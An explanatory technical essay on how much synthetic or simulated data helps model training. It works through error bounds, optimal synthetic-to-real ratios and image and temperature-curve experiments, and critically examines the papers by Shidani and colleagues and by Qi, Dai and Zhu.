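Rare cases are a different obstacle. If one kind of patient makes up 1 percent of real cases, 1,000 examples include about ten such patients, and Hoeffding's inequality places the true error rate for them only within 43 percentage points of the measured rate. If an event occurs once in 10,000 cases, 1,000 examples have a 90 percent chance of including none.

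The conditions of interest may also not have occurred yet. An agency facing a new pathogen has labelled data from earlier outbreaks, but those data come from a different distribution. Within a single pandemic, two years of weekly forecasts for 50 states give about 5,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and these share the same virus and many of the same policies, so they bound the error less tightly than 5,000 independent examples would.

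### Simulated data as a regulariser

A developer can also add the labelled real examples to the training data. Consider the simplest case, estimating a real average from n measurements with variance σ² and a simulator whose own answer is wrong by b. If the simulator's answer has weight s and the real average has weight 1 − s, the expected squared error is

(1 − s)²·σ²/n + s²·b².

Giving the simulator more weight reduces the noise from the small real sample but adds bias. With σ = 1, n = 100 and b = 0.1, either source alone has an error of 0.01, and an equal mixture has an error of 0.005. With n = 10,000, the best weight for the simulator is 1 percent.

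Minimizing the usual error bounds does not give this optimum, because they add the sizes of the two errors as if noise and bias always had the same sign. The resulting bound, (1 − s)·σ/√n + s·b, is a straight line in s, so its lowest value is at one end. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard bounds for pooled data have the same defect. Minimizing them leads to using either no synthetic data or as much as possible, depending on whether the discrepancy between the distributions exceeds a constant times 1/√n.

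Their alternative treats synthetic data as a regulariser, meaning a part of the training loss that makes the predictor less sensitive to individual examples. They minimise (1 − s) times the average loss on n real examples plus s times the expected loss on synthetic data. Let g be the best predictor in the class for real data, and let ε be the most that replacing one real example can change the trained predictor's loss at any point. The proof has three steps:

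1. Replacing the real risk of the trained predictor by its risk on the mixture costs at most s·K·W2. Here W2 is the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances, and K limits how fast the average loss can change with it.
2. The risk on the mixture exceeds the training loss by at most (1 − s)·ε on average, because only the real part of the training loss depends on the sample.
3. The training loss is on average at most R_P(g) + s·K·W2, because the trained predictor has the lowest training loss in the class.

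Together they give

average R_P(f̂) ≤ R_P(g) + 2s·K·W2 + (1 − s)·ε.

It remains to bound ε. Two training runs that differ in one real example still share the same synthetic loss, which keeps their predictors close together on synthetic data, and more so when s is large. If predictions change slowly between nearby inputs, the two predictors are also close on real inputs near the synthetic ones. Leaving out constants, the final bound is

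R_P(g) + s·W2 + (1 − s)·[R_P(g)/s + 1/(s·n) + W2]^(2/(d+2)),

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which excludes classification error, and that the predictors are Lipschitz and differ from one another by a limited amount. It also requires a large enough real sample and small enough values of R_P(g) and W2. The omitted constants also multiply R_P(g), so the result is of little use for a task with much unavoidable error.

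Shidani and colleagues describe the bound as U-shaped in s. It rises to infinity as s approaches zero because the proof relies only on the synthetic data to stabilise training, although training on real data alone may work well. Near s = 1, it rises only if the bias term is larger than the sensitivity term. With d = 10, W2 = 0.01 and every constant equal to 1, the bias term there is 0.01 and the bracket raised to its power is at least 0.46, so the bound is lowest with synthetic data alone. The bound's dependence on dimension also makes real data look less valuable than it often is. At d = 10 the exponent is 1/6, so halving the bracket lowers the sensitivity term by only 11 percent.

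### A formula for the best amount

Shidani and colleagues derive an explicit optimum for kernel regression. Their version shrinks the fitted function towards the function that generates the synthetic labels, rather than towards zero as ordinary kernel ridge regression does. This helps if the label-generating function is closer to the truth than zero is. The synthetic inputs have the same distribution as the real ones, so the simulator is wrong only in its labels.

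With N synthetic examples and v = N/n, the test error is at most a constant times

(𝒟 + σ²)/(n·v²) + v^(2−1/(4r))·𝒟,

where 𝒟 measures the discrepancy between the true and synthetic functions, σ² is the label noise and r, at least ½, describes how smooth the kernel is. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best amount proportional to

(1 + σ²/𝒟)^(4r/(16r−1)) · n^((12r−1)/(16r−1)).

(The paper prints 16r + 1 and 12r + 1, apparently because of an algebra error.) The exponents are close to ¼ and ¾ for every permitted r. With sixteen times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data is therefore about eight times as large, and the best ratio of synthetic to real data halves.

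The formula has two odd properties. As the generator gets worse and 𝒟 grows, the first factor approaches 1, so the recommended amount never falls below roughly n^(3/4), even for a useless generator. The recommended amount also depends on the units of the labels, because 𝒟 is proportional to the unit and σ² to its square. This probably explains a sensitivity the researchers report. On image data, the formula gave 1.958 synthetic images per real one, close to the observed best ratio of 2, when they used the variance of the raw values, but only 0.12 after they normalised the data.

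There is a best number of synthetic examples only if every example counts equally, because the number then determines the weight s. Someone who can easily run a simulator many times can instead choose the number and the weight separately. In the averaging example, the best plan is to run the simulator as many times as possible and give the runs a combined weight of one half.

### Small photographs and brain scans

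Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a classifier on 500 real images plus varying numbers of images from a diffusion model. Accuracy kept rising as they added synthetic images from the best generator, but levelled off or fell with noisier generators.

In the other test, a network had to outline lesions in brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. Its training set contained 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and the researchers added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic slices per real one. As they added more synthetic slices, the loss on 20 other real scans fell and then rose, whereas it fell steadily when they added real scans instead. When they deliberately made the generator worse by stopping its 600 denoising steps 50, 150 or 300 steps early, the rise became steeper and the best ratio of synthetic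 to real slices became smaller, as the theory predicts. They recommend one to two synthetic examples per real one.

Both generators were trained on far more real images than the networks that used their output. The CIFAR-10 generator was trained on 50,000 real images, a hundred times as many as the classifier, and the scan generator on the rest of one research organisation's collection. The synthetic images therefore carried information that the small training sets lacked, and the recommended ratio may not apply to a generator trained without so much extra real data.

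It is safer to choose the ratio by training with several ratios and comparing the results on held-out labelled data. The brain-scan comparison took about 222 GPU-hours. Shidani and colleagues estimate that their formula could save up to 90 percent of the training compute, but that saving is of little use if the formula's answer changes sixteenfold with the scale of the data.

### How much synthetic data can help

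Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, bound the error of synthetic training from above and below, which limits both how badly and how well it can do. Their bounds apply to data in which each example is a curve, such as a year of daily temperatures. They use the Wasserstein-1 distance because total variation (TV) is 1, its maximum, even for two Gaussian distributions over curves that differ only slightly in scale.

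Their argument compares training on N synthetic curves with training on N real ones. Suppose that moving one training curve by a distance t changes the trained predictor's real risk by at most K·t/N, so that each example matters less in a larger sample. Pair every synthetic curve with a real one, at an average distance of W1. Exchanging all N curves changes the expected risk by at most N·(K/N)·W1, so

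r(N) − K·W1 ≤ expected risk from N synthetic curves ≤ r(N) + K·W1,

where r(N) is the expected risk after training on N real curves. For less stable learners the penalty can grow with N.

Suppose r(N) = 1/√N and K·W1 = 0.02. With 100 real curves the risk is 0.1. With 400 synthetic curves it is between 0.03 and 0.07, so replacing the real sample with the synthetic one lowers the risk by 0.03 to 0.07. The lower limit on the risk is new, and it rules out 400 synthetic curves being worth much more than 400 real ones. More generally, if K·W1 is no larger than r(n), enough synthetic curves do at least as well as n real ones. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute W1 for a trained generator, so they test only the theory's practical consequences.

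In one test, a classifier had to distinguish temperature curves recorded in Madrid from those recorded in Valladolid. Trained on 232 real curves, it had an AUC of 0.636, where AUC is the probability that it ranks a random Valladolid curve above a random Madrid one. Adding four times as many synthetic curves raised the AUC to 0.756. With eight times as many, the AUC fell to about 0.70, and it then settled near 0.71. Only 54 of the real curves came from Valladolid, and generating synthetic curves for Valladolid alone raised the AUC the most, to 0.824.

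Qi and colleagues compare this rise and fall with their theorem predicting a best volume, but the theorem assumes that the penalty grows at least in proportion to the volume up to some point. The two-sided bound for stable learners does not imply a fall, since both of its limits decrease as N grows. The test set is also too small to show whether the fall is real. It had 50 curves, 11 of them from Valladolid, and Hoeffding's inequality leaves an uncertainty of 19 percentage points in accuracy measured on 50 independent examples. In another test, predicting the sugar content of grapes from 165 spectra, synthetic data raised the explained share of the variance from 0.658 to 0.747. The share then stayed flat as the synthetic data increased to twenty times the volume of the real data.

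### Generators fitted to the same real data

The generator in these tests learned from the same real curves as the classifier. If the classifier trains on synthetic curves alone, the two-sided bound needs no extra term, because it holds for any fixed generator and the real sample affects only W1. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic curves is harder to analyse, because they are no longer independent.

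Suppose, as an extreme case, that a generator has memorised its 1,000 training images and returns random copies of them. A training set of those 1,000 real images and 8,000 copies has 9,000 examples but only the information in the 1,000 real ones. Replacing one real image would also replace about eight of the copies. A sampling error computed for 9,000 independent examples would therefore be three times too small.

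In the bound from *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, 𝒯 measures this dependence. It is the largest change, in TV, that replacing one real example can make to the distribution of the whole synthetic batch. Leaving out constants and the terms for the classifier's own stability and training loss, the bound on excess risk is

2s·L·TV(P,Q) + L·√(ln(1/δ)/(n + N)) + (1 − s)·L·𝒯·ln(n)·ln(1/δ),

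where s = N/(n + N). For the memorising generator, 𝒯 is the probability that a batch contains a copy of the replaced image, which is 0.63 when N = n = 1,000. The last term then exceeds L, and the bound is vacuous.

Qi and colleagues avoid 𝒯 without setting aside any real curves for the generator. Once the real sample is fixed, the synthetic curves are independent of one another. This lets Qi and colleagues bound the errors of the real and synthetic parts separately and add the two probabilities of failure. However, the estimation error in their bound is that of the smaller part, so adding synthetic curves cannot bring it below the rate for n real curves. The bound can therefore show that mixing does limited harm, but not that it helps.

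The bound with 𝒯 uses the larger sample size n + N, but it does not predict a benefit in practice either. On CIFAR-10, adding eight synthetic images per real one to 45,000 real images lowers the sampling term by about 0.005. The most realistic generator has a TV of at least 0.03, so the first term rises by at least 0.05. Yet the measured accuracy of one network, ConvNeXt-V2, rose from 82.5 to 91.9 percent.

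The same paper points out a simpler limit. Adding synthetic data can never reduce the risk by more than the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone. ResNet-18, an older network that already reached 94.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, could gain at most about 5 percentage points, and with the three more realistic generators it lost between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Part of ConvNeXt-V2's gain may come from longer training, since the number of passes through the data was fixed and nine times as many images meant nine times as many training steps. Ordinary augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped or distorted copies of real images, matched most of the largest gains with the same number of steps.

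The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, when the researchers kept only part of the real data and refitted the generator to that part. Each mixture has one generated image for each real image.

| Share of real images kept | Real images only | With diffusion model | With ordinary augmentation | Lower limit on the generator's TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
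| 20% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 71.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 0.17 |

Synthetic images helped only when real ones were scarce, which is consistent with the averaging example. But scarcity also made the generator worse, because it was trained on the same few images. The generator adds no real observations beyond those images, so any benefit must come from the assumptions built into its architecture and training.

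A mechanistic simulator can contribute knowledge from outside the real sample, such as how infections spread. If its developers finished it before seeing that sample, 𝒯 is zero. If they tuned its prior or its noise to the sample and then train on both simulated and real data, the simulated data depend on the real sample, and only labelled examples not used in the tuning can validate the result.
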